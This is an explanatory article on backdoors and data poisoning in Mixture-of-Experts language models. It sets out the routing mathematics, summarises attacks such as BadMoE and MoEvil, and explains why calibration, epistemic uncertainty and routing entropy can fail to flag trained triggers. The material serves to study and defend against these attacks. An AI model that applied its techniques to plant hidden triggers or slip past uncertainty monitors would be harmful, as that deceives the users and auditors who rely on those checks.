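# Backdoors and data poisoning in Mixture-of-Experts models, and why uncertainty signals can miss them

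## How expert routing works, and what backdoors and uncertainty scores are

A Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small network, called the router, picks a few of them to process each piece of input. This lets engineers build very large models that need fairly little computation to run, and the design has become standard. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena, a public leaderboard for chatbots, uses it.

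People download models with public weights, train them further, merge them and upload the results. Anyone who does this can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, phrase or image patch appears in the input. In an MoE model, the attacker can put most of that behaviour into a few experts that ordinary inputs rarely use. A monitor could flag inputs that produce uncertain answers, but whether this would catch a backdoor depends on what the uncertainty scores measure and how the model routes inputs to experts.

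### Inside an MoE layer

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In an ordinary "dense" model, each layer has two parts. Attention mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many and adds a router.

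Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, sets out the routing step by step. The router stores one learned vector per expert and takes the dot product of each with the token's vector. That gives one score per expert, and the score is high where the two vectors point the same way. A softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The router keeps the *k* largest shares, sets the others to zero and rescales the survivors so that they again sum to one. These rescaled shares are the routing weights. The layer then runs only the chosen experts, multiplies each output by its routing weight, and adds the results:

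$$y(x) = S(x) + \sum_{i \in T(x)} w_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the token's vector, *T(x)* the set of *k* chosen experts, *w* the routing weights and *E* the experts' outputs. *S(x)* is the output of any shared experts, which process every token and bypass the router. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) write the layer in this form in *BADMOE* and set *S(x)* to zero for models without shared experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 routed ones in each MoE layer, while Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B have no shared experts, according to the architecture table in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026).

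In a layer with four experts and *k* = 2, a token might get router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48, so the softmax gives shares of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer keeps the two largest shares and rescales them to routing weights of 0.73 and 0.27. It doesn't run the third and fourth experts on this token. If the first expert's output is 1.0 in some position and the second's is 3.0, the layer's output there is 0.73 × 1.0 + 0.27 × 3.0 = 1.54. The second expert contributes more than half of that, despite its smaller weight, because its output is larger.

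Real models compute these weights in different ways. *MOEVIL* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that picks the top *k* scores first and applies the softmax only to those, which yields the same 0.73 and 0.27. Li and Wicker's version leaves out the rescaling, so the weights stay at 0.64 and 0.24.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a bigger departure. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) explains that its router puts each score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The router then adds a correction bias specific to each expert when it picks the experts, but leaves the bias out of the weights. With the scores above and no bias, the top two experts have sigmoid values of 0.88 and 0.73, which give weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A bias of 0.3 would raise the third expert from 0.50 to 0.80, so the router would pick it over the second expert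 even though it matches the token less well. These biases are one more short list of numbers for an auditor to check, because changing them can redirect tokens without altering any expert.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or about 3.7%, are active for any one token, according to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026). The router in each MoE layer picks 16 of 896 experts, which is under 2%. The active share of parameters is higher because attention and the shared experts run for every token. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, only one of them dense, so 92 routers each assign a token to 16 experts, for a total of 1,472 assignments.

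Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, meaning K3 after further training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights became available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in November 2026. Moonshot AI made both versions, but when someone else does the further training, users have to trust them as well as the original developer.

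Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router learns along with them, and without correction it tends to send most tokens to a few favourites while the others get too little data to learn anything, a failure that engineers call routing collapse. Developers counter it with an extra penalty during training. Li gives the usual form:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

*N* is the number of experts, *f* is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert *i*, and *P* is the average softmax share that expert *i* receives. With four experts in equal use, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert takes every token with a share close to 1, the penalty is close to 4. The balance holds only on average over mixed batches, so an expert that handles a lot of computer code may sit idle on film reviews. BadMoE, the attack that Wang and colleagues built, changes idle experts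 like this.

Li and Wicker show that small random noise in the input changes which experts the router picks, so an unusual route for a token is weak evidence of tampering by itself.

### Backdoors, poisoned data and who can plant them

The feature that activates a backdoor is called its trigger. The idea goes back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign classifier to label stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs.

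The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker places chosen examples in the training data. Wang and colleagues describe the training set as a mixture of clean pairs, each a prompt with its proper answer, and poisoned pairs, in which the prompt contains the trigger and the answer is the attacker's. Ordinary training reduces the error on both kinds of pair at once. Learning one kind interferes little with learning the other, because the model can learn to give the attacker's answer only when the trigger is present.

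Data poisoning and backdoors overlap, but either can occur without the other. Poisoned data can make a model worse in general without creating a trigger. An attacker who has the weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning any training data, by editing the weights directly or adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations. Wang and colleagues list another method for language models that reason in steps, in which the attacker inserts a false step into the reasoning.

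Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR) and the model's clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose an attacker wants negative film reviews to be labelled "positive", and the model does this for 190 of 200 negative reviews that contain the trigger. The ASR is 95%. A clean model might mislabel 10 of the same 200, so the fair baseline is 5%. ASR also means little without clean accuracy, since a broken model that answers "positive" to everything has an ASR of 100%. A backdoor is dangerous when ASR is high and clean accuracy has barely changed, because a user without the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

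How much an attacker can do depends on which stage of the model's production they control. In BadMoE, the attacker downloads a whole checkpoint (a saved set of weights), alters it and releases it again, and has no influence after that. According to Wang and colleagues, BadSwitch, another attack on MoE language models, needs control over routing while the model runs. In Kim and colleagues' MoEvil attack, the attacker publishes a single specialised model and waits for a company to build it into an MoE as one expert. An attacker who only contributes training data never handles any weights.

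| What the attacker does | Parts within reach | Parts out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a whole checkpoint (Wang and colleagues) | Every stored weight: routed and shared experts, routers, attention | The software that runs the model; later changes by the user |
| Controls the serving code | Routing at run time, and the text that goes in and out | Copies of the model that other people run |
| Supplies one expert (Kim and colleagues) | The weights of that expert, before the merger | Routers, other experts, and the training that follows the merger |
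| Contributes training data | No weights directly; through training, any weight that the developer updates | The architecture, the code, and the choice of which parts to train |

Researchers disagree about which of these kinds of access deserves the most worry. Kim and colleagues object that BadMoE assumes access to the training of the MoE itself, which limits its relevance to companies that build their own. Wang and colleagues consider a different scenario, in which the victim downloads a finished model from a public site and the uploader has full access to the weights. Both groups seem right about the victims they consider. Control of the serving code is harder to take seriously as a separate threat, because whoever runs the software could rewrite the model's answers directly and would hardly need a backdoor. Experiments with that kind of access still help show how strongly a route can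 steer an output.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it picks. A language model does the same for possible next tokens. Confidence in a long free-form reply is much harder to determine, so Li tests on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to assign probabilities to a few options.

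Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. Among all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

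$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.90 and 51 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.60 and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.05. The first bin is overconfident and the second is underconfident, but ECE doesn't distinguish them because it uses the absolute value of each gap. The maximum calibration error is a stricter measure that uses the largest gap in any bin instead of the average.

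ECE measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy on a particular set of test inputs, more than how good its answers are. For example, temperature scaling, a common fix that Li describes, divides the model's output scores by a single number before the final softmax. This brings confidence closer to accuracy but leaves all the model's answers unchanged, including the wrong ones.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to estimate them

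A model can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. For example, a review that reads only "It was long" could be praise or complaint, and more training data would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, as with a review in a language the model has rarely seen, and more data would reduce it.

The standard way to pull them apart is to ask several plausible models instead of one. For *M* models, where *p* with subscript *m* is the prediction of model *m* and *H* is entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability), the epistemic part is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model:

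$$I = H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p_m(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the aleatoric uncertainty, the part present in each model's own prediction.

If two models both assign 50/50 probabilities to a yes-or-no question, their average is also 50/50. The entropy of the average and the average of their entropies are both 0.69 (in natural-log units), so the difference is zero because the models agree that the case is a toss-up. If one assigns 90/10 and the other 10/90, the average is again 50/50 with an entropy of 0.69, but each model alone has an entropy of only 0.33. The difference of 0.37 measures their disagreement. The formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is correct, so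 if both models assign 99/1, the difference is zero even when they are wrong.

In principle, the "plausible models" are all the settings of the weights that fit the training data, each counted in proportion to its probability given that data. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so practitioners use approximations. For a deep ensemble, the developer trains a handful of networks separately from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as the score. Most people can't train a large language model several times. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model, which it runs repeatedly with a random selection of units switched off, treating the spread of the answers as if they came from different models. Because all those runs use variations on one set of trained weights, they explore much less of the range of plausible models than an ensemble does.

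Li and Wicker propose to put the randomness only in the router, where it adds less than 1% extra computation. Across three families of MoE models, their method cut calibration error by up to 94% and improved detection of inputs from outside the training domain. These are good results for naturally unfamiliar inputs, but they may not carry over to a trigger that an attacker has trained into the model, because the model has seen it before.

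Routing entropy is cheaper still, because the router computes the necessary numbers anyway. It is the entropy of the router's shares over all the experts:

$$H_{\text{route}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \ln s_i$$

Routing entropy is 0.95 in the four-expert example, against a maximum of 1.39 when all four shares are equal. Raising the first score from 2 to 5 lowers it to 0.15, because nearly all the probability then sits on one expert. Routing entropy is at best a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from a single router with fixed weights and so doesn't measure disagreement between models. People use high entropy as a sign that the input is unfamiliar to the model, and sometimes it may be, but a familiar token that suits two experts equally well also has high entropy. Entropy also depends on training choices. Some developers penalise large router scores, which keeps the shares more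 even. For a sigmoid router like Kimi K3's, the scores do not sum to one, so the analyst has to choose how to normalise them before computing entropy. For these reasons, comparing raw entropy values between two models is risky.

Any of these scores can serve as a detector, and researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn input with a trigger gets a higher score than a randomly drawn input without one. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank triggered inputs below ordinary ones, which happens with an uncertainty score if triggered inputs make the model more certain.

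A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. For example, a detector that catches 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would raise 90 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones on a million inputs, 100 of them with triggers. For such imbalanced data, Li also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account the share of flagged inputs that were flagged correctly.

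## Theory: how far one tampered expert can move the output

An MoE layer adds up the outputs of its chosen experts, so anyone who knows the routing weights can calculate how changing one expert affects the total. The current version of Wang and colleagues' BadMoE paper uses this to bound how far infected experts (those whose weights an attacker has changed) can move their layer's output.

### The change in one layer

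Suppose a token with vector *x* goes through the layer twice, once with the original experts and once with the attacker's versions. Let *A* be the set of infected experts, and let *E′* with subscript *i* be the output of expert *i* after the attacker has changed it. The calculation holds routing fixed: the same vector reaches the layer both times, and the router picks the same experts with the same weights. The honest experts and any shared experts then contribute the same amounts to both totals, so they cancel when one total is subtracted from the other:

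$$y'(x) - y(x) = \sum_{i \in A \cap T(x)} w_i(x)\,\big(E'_i(x) - E_i(x)\big)$$

The sum runs over the experts that are infected and chosen for this token. Each one contributes the difference between its new and old outputs, multiplied by its routing weight. The equation is exact whatever is inside the experts.

In the four-expert example from the previous section, the second expert has a routing weight of 0.27 and an output of 3.0 in one position. If an attacker raises that output to 8.0, the layer's output there rises by 0.27 × 5 = 1.35, from 1.54 to 2.89.

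Real output vectors have many positions, so the size of a change needs a single number. The usual choice is the norm, written with double bars, which is the length of the vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. This gives the bound:

$$\|y'(x) - y(x)\| \;\le\; \sum_{i \in A \cap T(x)} w_i(x)\,\|E'_i(x) - E_i(x)\| \;\le\; m_A(x)\,\max_{i \in A \cap T(x)} \|E'_i(x) - E_i(x)\|$$

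Here *m_A* is the total routing weight that the infected experts receive on this token. The layer's output shifts by at most this total multiplied by the largest change in any single infected expert's output. If the largest change has norm 5, a total routing weight of 0.02 limits the shift to 0.1, and a total of 0.40 limits it to 2.0.

The true shift can be smaller than the bound. Suppose the 0.40 is split between two infected experts, one with a weight of 0.30 and a change of norm 5, and the other with a weight of 0.10 and a change of norm 2. The weighted norms add up to 1.7, which is below 2.0, and if the two changes point in opposite directions, the actual shift is 1.3. When the router picks just one infected expert, nothing can cancel and the bound is exact.

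The mathematics of the BadMoE bound is ordinary and hard to dispute. Engineers who compress MoE models use much the same algebra to work out how changing the experts affects a layer. *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression* (2026) considers the same set-up, in which the expert weights change but the routing does not, and bounds the squared norm using two other standard inequalities. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) applies the triangle inequality to removed experts, and bounds their combined contribution by the sum of each expert's routing weight times its output norm.

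### Why an attacker needs a route as well as a changed expert

If the router doesn't choose an infected expert for a token, that expert's weight is zero and it has no direct effect on that token. Tests that use only inputs that never reach the infected experts will therefore produce exactly the same layer outputs as they would with the original experts, however badly the attacker has altered them. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows that removing an expert to compress a model causes error only on tokens for which the router would have picked it, and that the main part of that error is proportional to the expert's routing weight.

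When the router picks a tampered expert, the clean experts picked with it dilute its effect. If 16 experts share a token equally, each has a weight of 1/16, so a change of norm 5 in one expert's output changes the layer's output by a norm of 0.31. Kim and colleagues observed this dilution when they put a single poisoned expert among safe ones.

The average shift in a layer's output also depends on how many experts the layer has. If the routing weights sum to one and the router uses all experts equally, two infected experts receive an average total weight of 2/8 = 0.25 in Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts per layer, and 2/64, or about 0.03, in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64. If infection changes each expert's output by at most 5 in norm, the average shift is at most 1.25 in Mixtral and 0.16 in OLMoE. An attacker can lower these averages on ordinary text by choosing rarely used experts.

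Low routing weight on clean inputs helps the attacker stay hidden because it keeps clean accuracy intact. Lasby and colleagues scored experts by routing weight and output norm together and removed those that contributed least. Removing half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, reduced accuracy on code generation by no more than 2%. If a model can do without half its experts on a task, a user who tests it on that task may well miss a change to two of them. The comparison isn't perfect, since a rewritten expert can produce large outputs where a removed one produces none.

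On triggered inputs, the same dilution weakens the attack, but the attacker can compensate by making the change larger or by getting more routing weight. Shifting the layer's output by 2.0 takes a change of norm 100 if the total weight is 0.02, but only norm 5 if the total weight is 0.40. The larger change is risky because it would shift the output by 40 if the router gave the infected expert a weight of 0.40 on a clean token, which could visibly damage ordinary answers. An auditor could also look for unusually large outputs from one expert.

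A backdoor therefore works best if the trigger raises the infected experts' routing weight from almost nothing to a substantial share. The attacker can search for trigger words that the existing router already sends to the chosen experts, as in BadMoE. An attacker with access to the router can instead change its weights or selection biases. The attacker in Kim and colleagues' work does not modify the router, but trains the expert so that the vectors for harmful answers resemble those for its legitimate speciality.

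Shared experts are an exception because they bypass the router. A change to one enters the layer's output without being scaled down by a router weight, on both clean and triggered inputs, which makes a backdoor there harder to hide. Wang and colleagues attacked a DeepSeek model that has two shared experts, but they chose their targets from the routed experts.

### What the bound doesn't cover

A limit on the size of a shift does not restrict its direction, and direction can matter more. Suppose the later layers classify a review as positive when the token's vector has a component above zero along one particular direction. If that component is −0.05, a shift of 0.1 along the direction reverses the answer, while a shift of 2.0 at right angles to it has no effect. Nothing steers compression errors in a harmful direction, but an attacker trains the infected experts until their changes point in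 one. A small limit is therefore less reassuring in a security audit than in a compression study.

The effect of a shift of 2.0 also depends on the size of the vector it changes. A model normally adds the MoE layer's output to the incoming vector, then normalises the result before the next layer uses it. A shift of 2.0 is a large change to a vector of length 4 but a minor one to a vector of length 200.

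The bound also applies to one token in one layer, but a backdoor has to affect the answer, which the model usually writes several tokens after the trigger. If only the trigger's tokens go to the infected experts, those experts can affect the answer only through attention in later layers, which the bound doesn't cover. Later layers may shrink or amplify the shift.

Later layers can amplify a shift in a token's vector through their own routers. Suppose two experts in the next MoE layer have scores of 1.00 and 0.98, and only the higher-scoring one makes the top *k*. If their router vectors differ by a vector of norm 1, shifting the token's vector by 0.1 can change the gap between the scores by up to 0.1, which is five times the original gap. The router may then pick the other expert, causing a jump in this layer's output even though none of its experts is infected.

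The damage from such a jump depends on how different the two experts are. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) shows in theory that an MoE becomes less robust when the highest-weighted experts for an input compute sufficiently different functions. In the paper's tests on the image collection ImageNet, though, trained models tolerated changes in the choice of experts well, because the experts were partly redundant. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental swaps between uninfected experts, but much less so about swaps that bring in an infected expert, which the attacker has trained to behave differently.

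Fixed routing is itself a strong assumption. If the attacker also changes the routing weights from *w* to *w′*, the difference between the two outputs has a second part:

$$y'(x) - y(x) = \sum_{i} w'_i(x)\,\big(E'_i(x) - E_i(x)\big) + \sum_{i} \big(w'_i(x) - w_i(x)\big)\,E_i(x)$$

The sums now run over all routed experts, with a weight of zero for any that the router leaves out. The first part is the sum of the infected experts' output changes, each multiplied by that expert's new routing weight. The second part comes only from rerouting and can be large even if the attacker alters no expert. In the four-expert example, suppose a changed selection bias makes the router pick the third expert, whose output is −4.0, instead of the second. The routing weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the layer's output falls from 1.54 to 0.40.

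BadMoE doesn't change the router's weights, but the assumption doesn't fully describe the attack. In the experiments in the paper's first version, Wang and colleagues trained the attention layers along with the infected experts. This changes the vectors that reach the router and may change its choices. The bound covers only what the infected experts add when everything else stays the same, which is part of the difference between the attacked model and the one the attacker downloaded.

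A defender can use the bound most easily when the original checkpoint is available. Comparing the two sets of weights shows which experts have changed, and running both versions of an expert on the same vectors gives the size of the change. Without the original, the defender doesn't know which experts belong in *A* or how far their outputs have moved. Even with the original, the routing weight measured on clean text may be very different from the one an unknown trigger produces.

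### From "dominating experts" to a bound

In the first version of the BadMoE paper, Wang and colleagues made the much bolder claim that they had rigorously proved the existence of a few "dominating experts" whose outputs can determine the output of the whole MoE. They called an expert dominating if the distribution of the layer's output is close to that of the expert's own weighted output. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

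The proof uses a heavily simplified layer in which each expert is a single vector of weights that produces one number, and the router picks two experts. It assumes that the token vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so both experts' outputs and their sum are also Gaussian. Wang and colleagues let the first expert's weights grow without limit while the second's stay bounded. The second expert's contribution becomes negligible by comparison, and the KL divergence approaches zero.

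For example, suppose the two experts have equal routing weights, outputs that average zero and vary independently, and weights of the same size. The KL divergence between the layer's output and the first expert's weighted output is then about 0.15. If the first expert's weights become ten times larger, the divergence falls to about 0.00002. The calculation is correct, but it shows only that a large enough term dominates a sum. It doesn't show that such experts exist in any trained model, where weights are finite, or that an attacker could create one without making its outputs noticeably large.

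The definition requires the divergence to be below every positive threshold, which means it must be exactly zero. The proof shows only the weaker result that, for each threshold, some sufficiently large set of weights brings the divergence below it.

Matching distributions also don't guarantee matching outputs. Suppose the expert outputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the routing weights are equal, and the second expert's output is always minus twice the first's. The layer's output is then the exact negative of the first expert's weighted output on every input. Because a Gaussian centred on zero is symmetric, the two distributions are identical and the KL divergence is zero. The first expert therefore meets the definition of dominating, even though the layer's output always has the opposite sign.

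Even a sound proof would have covered only one layer, and would not have shown that controlling that layer means controlling the model's answer. The revision makes a more limited claim, though its upper bound applies to experts of any form and needs no Gaussian assumption. Wang and colleagues now state that a large routing share doesn't guarantee the attacker's chosen output. The two results are compatible, because the new bound grows without limit if the attacker can change an expert by any amount. But the revised theory no longer implies that a few infected experts will control the model, and Wang and colleagues rely on causal tests of attacked models to check whether they do.

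## Theory: why calibration and epistemic uncertainty give no guarantee

An auditor who lacks the original checkpoint and has no trigger to test may turn to uncertainty scores. These scores take little compute, and Li and Wicker's routing method has improved them for MoE models. But Li and Wicker warn that better scores do not by themselves prevent data poisoning or triggered backdoors in experts or routers. The reasons depend on what each score measures, and most of these reasons have exceptions that a defender can use.

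### Calibration is an average over the test set

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends mostly on the inputs that are common in the test set. Suppose a tester starts with clean inputs and adds triggered ones until they make up a share *e* of the total. In the ECE formula, each input contributes the difference between its correctness (1 or 0) and the model's confidence, divided by the number of inputs. No single difference is larger than 1, so with fixed confidence bins the triggered inputs can add at most *e*:

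$$\text{ECE}_{\text{mixed}} \;\le\; (1-e)\,\text{ECE}_{\text{clean}} + e$$

Ten triggered inputs in 10,000 can therefore raise ECE by at most 0.001, for example from 0.050 on the clean inputs to 0.051 on the full set, even if the model answers all ten wrongly with complete confidence. Chance alone produces bigger differences. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its measured accuracy typically varies by about 0.004 between random test sets of 10,000 inputs.

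Confident wrong answers can lower ECE. Suppose 1,000 clean inputs fall into one bin with an average confidence of 0.90, and the model gets 920 of them right. Its accuracy is 0.92, so it is slightly underconfident, and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.02. If it also gets ten triggered inputs wrong at the same confidence, accuracy falls to 0.911 and the gap shrinks to 0.011.

Measuring calibration on a test set without triggers can't reveal a backdoor if the backdoored model gives the same answers as the original, with the same confidence, on every clean input. The two models then have exactly the same ECE. Most testers have only such test sets, because they don't know the trigger.

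*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check accuracy on held-out applications, but random spot checks will miss wrong behaviour on rare inputs. The company could sell applicants a service that guarantees approval by altering a few insignificant digits of the requested amount. The paper also defines a weak form of undetectability, in which the tester sees only certain averages over the data. ECE is one of the tests this tester can run, because it needs only one such average per bin.

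The bound helps the attacker only when triggered inputs are rare in the test set. If half the inputs contained the trigger and the model answered them wrongly with full confidence, ECE could reach about 0.5. Measuring calibration separately for groups of inputs could also expose the backdoor if one group happened to match the trigger. But a tester who can assemble a large set of triggered inputs hardly needs ECE, because the wrong answers would already lower the measured accuracy.

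### Poisoned examples count as evidence

Dilution is less of a problem for epistemic uncertainty, because a monitor can compute this uncertainty separately for each input. But epistemic uncertainty depends on how well the training data determine the answer, and the training data include the poisoned examples, which can therefore lower it.

A small Bayesian model shows the effect. Suppose it estimates the probability that inputs with a certain pattern have the label "positive". Before it sees any data, it treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). After *s* positive and *f* negative examples, its belief is Beta(*a*, *b*) with *a* = 1 + *s* and *b* = 1 + *f*. The mean and variance are:

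$$\text{mean} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}$$

If an attacker adds 100 examples that contain a trigger and are all labeled "positive", the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01. If a benign but rare pattern occurs three times, always labeled "positive", the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.16. A monitor that flags standard deviations above 0.10 would flag the benign pattern and miss the trigger.

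| Training examples with the pattern | Mean | Standard deviation | Flagged above 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned, all "positive" | 0.99 | 0.01 | No |
| 7 poisoned, all "positive" | 0.89 | 0.099 | No |
| 3 honest, all "positive" | 0.80 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 100 poisoned "positive", 50 honest "negative" | 0.66 | 0.04 | No |
| None | 0.50 | 0.29 | Yes |

Seven poisoned examples are enough to get under this threshold. Mutual information, the first section's measure of disagreement among plausible models, ranks the two main cases in the same order, at 0.004 for the trigger with 100 poisoned examples and 0.084 for the honest pattern.

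The Bayesian calculation is correct, but it assumes that the data come from a benign process. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) calls this assumption foundational but fragile. An attacker can violate it without inventing any records. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows how an attacker can push a Bayesian model's beliefs towards a chosen target by deleting some true observations and duplicating others. For example, suppose a pattern has four true records, three positive and one negative, which give a posterior mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If the attacker deletes the negative record and includes each positive one ten times, the mean rises to 0.97 and the standard deviation falls to 0.03.

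Carreau and colleagues could also corrupt chosen conclusions while barely affecting the others, much as a backdoor leaves clean accuracy intact. Their attacks show that better Bayesian inference doesn't correct for manipulated data. However, the attacks target general Bayesian models and use no triggers, so they don't show how easily the same method would work on a language model.

Two rows of the table show how a defender might still get a warning. If the trigger also occurs in 50 honest examples with the opposite label, epistemic uncertainty stays low, but the prediction becomes close to 50/50, which a total uncertainty score would detect. An attacker can avoid this conflict by choosing a trigger that almost never appears in honest text. The defender does better with data that the attacker never touched, because the trigger then has no examples and the standard deviation is 0.29.

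Real networks also don't keep a separate count for each pattern. A negative review with a trigger in it resembles thousands of clean negative reviews, which may pull the prediction back towards "negative" and make plausible models give different predictions. The strength of this effect depends on the network and the attack, so it has to be measured.

### Exact Bayesian inference can miss unfamiliar inputs too

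Clean data help only if the model becomes uncertain about inputs it has never seen. Many researchers expect this from Bayesian neural networks and blame failures on approximate inference. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that even exact inference doesn't guarantee this uncertainty.

The argument begins with a thought experiment. Suppose there are only two candidate functions, which give different answers on every input, and one of them generates training data within a limited range. A Bayesian learner soon rules out the other function, so no epistemic uncertainty remains, even on inputs far outside the range of the data.

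Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, so D'Angelo and Henning also studied infinitely wide networks. These behave like Gaussian processes, a class of models for which exact inference is possible in regression problems. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that determines how strongly the values at two inputs depend on each other. With the common RBF kernel, this dependence fades with distance. After one noise-free training example, and with a length scale of 1, the remaining variance at distance *d* from the example is:

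$$\sigma^2(d) = 1 - e^{-d^2}$$

The uncertainty is 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance 1 and almost 1 at distance 3. It is therefore high wherever data are missing, as a defender would want.

The kernel of a standard ReLU network lacks this property. Its variance before training differs from input to input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear relation between the kernel and distance. In one test, they trained infinitely wide ReLU networks to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The most uncertain digit image had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain image of clothing, although the training data contained only digits. This comparison of extremes shows that the two groups overlap, but it is weak evidence about their averages. On small problems, finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, had much the same uncertainty as infinite ones.

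D'Angelo and Henning also suggest that improving a model's predictions can make its uncertainty less useful as a warning of unfamiliar inputs. On data with a repeating pattern, a kernel with that repetition built in had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But its uncertainty stayed low far from the data, because the kernel extends the pattern there. The error ranges overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the conflict is plausible because prior knowledge helps a model generalise by ruling out alternatives, which also lowers its uncertainty.

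Although the paper isn't about backdoors, its most favourable case, the RBF kernel, is relevant to them. A poisoned training example reduces the variance at its location to zero, just as a clean one does. Even a model that reliably flags unfamiliar inputs would therefore fail to flag a trigger that was in its training data. A model with an ordinary architecture might also miss triggers that are new to it.

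### Router uncertainty measures which expert fits

Li wants to use router uncertainty to catch accidental routing mistakes. The wrong expert applies the wrong knowledge to a token, and the error can spread through later layers. A router is uncertain when it gives several experts similar scores for a token. But those scores contain no information about whether someone has tampered with the top-scoring expert.

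In the four-expert example from the first section, the router scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and routing entropy is 0.95. If the fourth expert is infected and a trigger raises its score to 5, entropy falls to 0.31, so the router looks more certain, and the infected expert gets a routing weight of 0.95. If the infection changes that expert's output by a vector of norm 5, the bound from the previous section allows the layer's output to shift by up to about 4.8.

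This jump in the score is hypothetical, and real shifts may be much smaller. Smaller shifts affect entropy differently:

| Fourth expert's score | Routing entropy | Fourth expert's routing weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (no trigger) | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

With a score of 2, the infected expert ties with the first one and entropy rises, so a monitor that looks for high entropy might catch it. With a score of 3, the infected expert supplies 73% of the routing weight, but entropy is exactly what it was without the trigger. The scores are then 3, 2, 1 and 0, with the same gaps as before, and entropy doesn't depend on which expert has which score.

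A monitor that records which experts run would detect the difference, at least if the fourth expert is normally idle. Routing data can therefore be useful where entropy is not, although harmless noise also changes routes.

Routing entropy is a modest detector even for its intended task. Li and Wicker used it to separate questions like those in the fine-tuning data of IBM's Granite model from questions in other subjects, and the average AUROC was only 0.65 with the standard router. Their best alternative, the variance of the router's scores under a learned distribution, reached 0.75. Another of their methods encourages the router to spread its choice evenly unless the training data strongly favour certain experts. This is sensible for honest data, but an attacker can poison the data so that they strongly favour sending triggered inputs to an infected expert.

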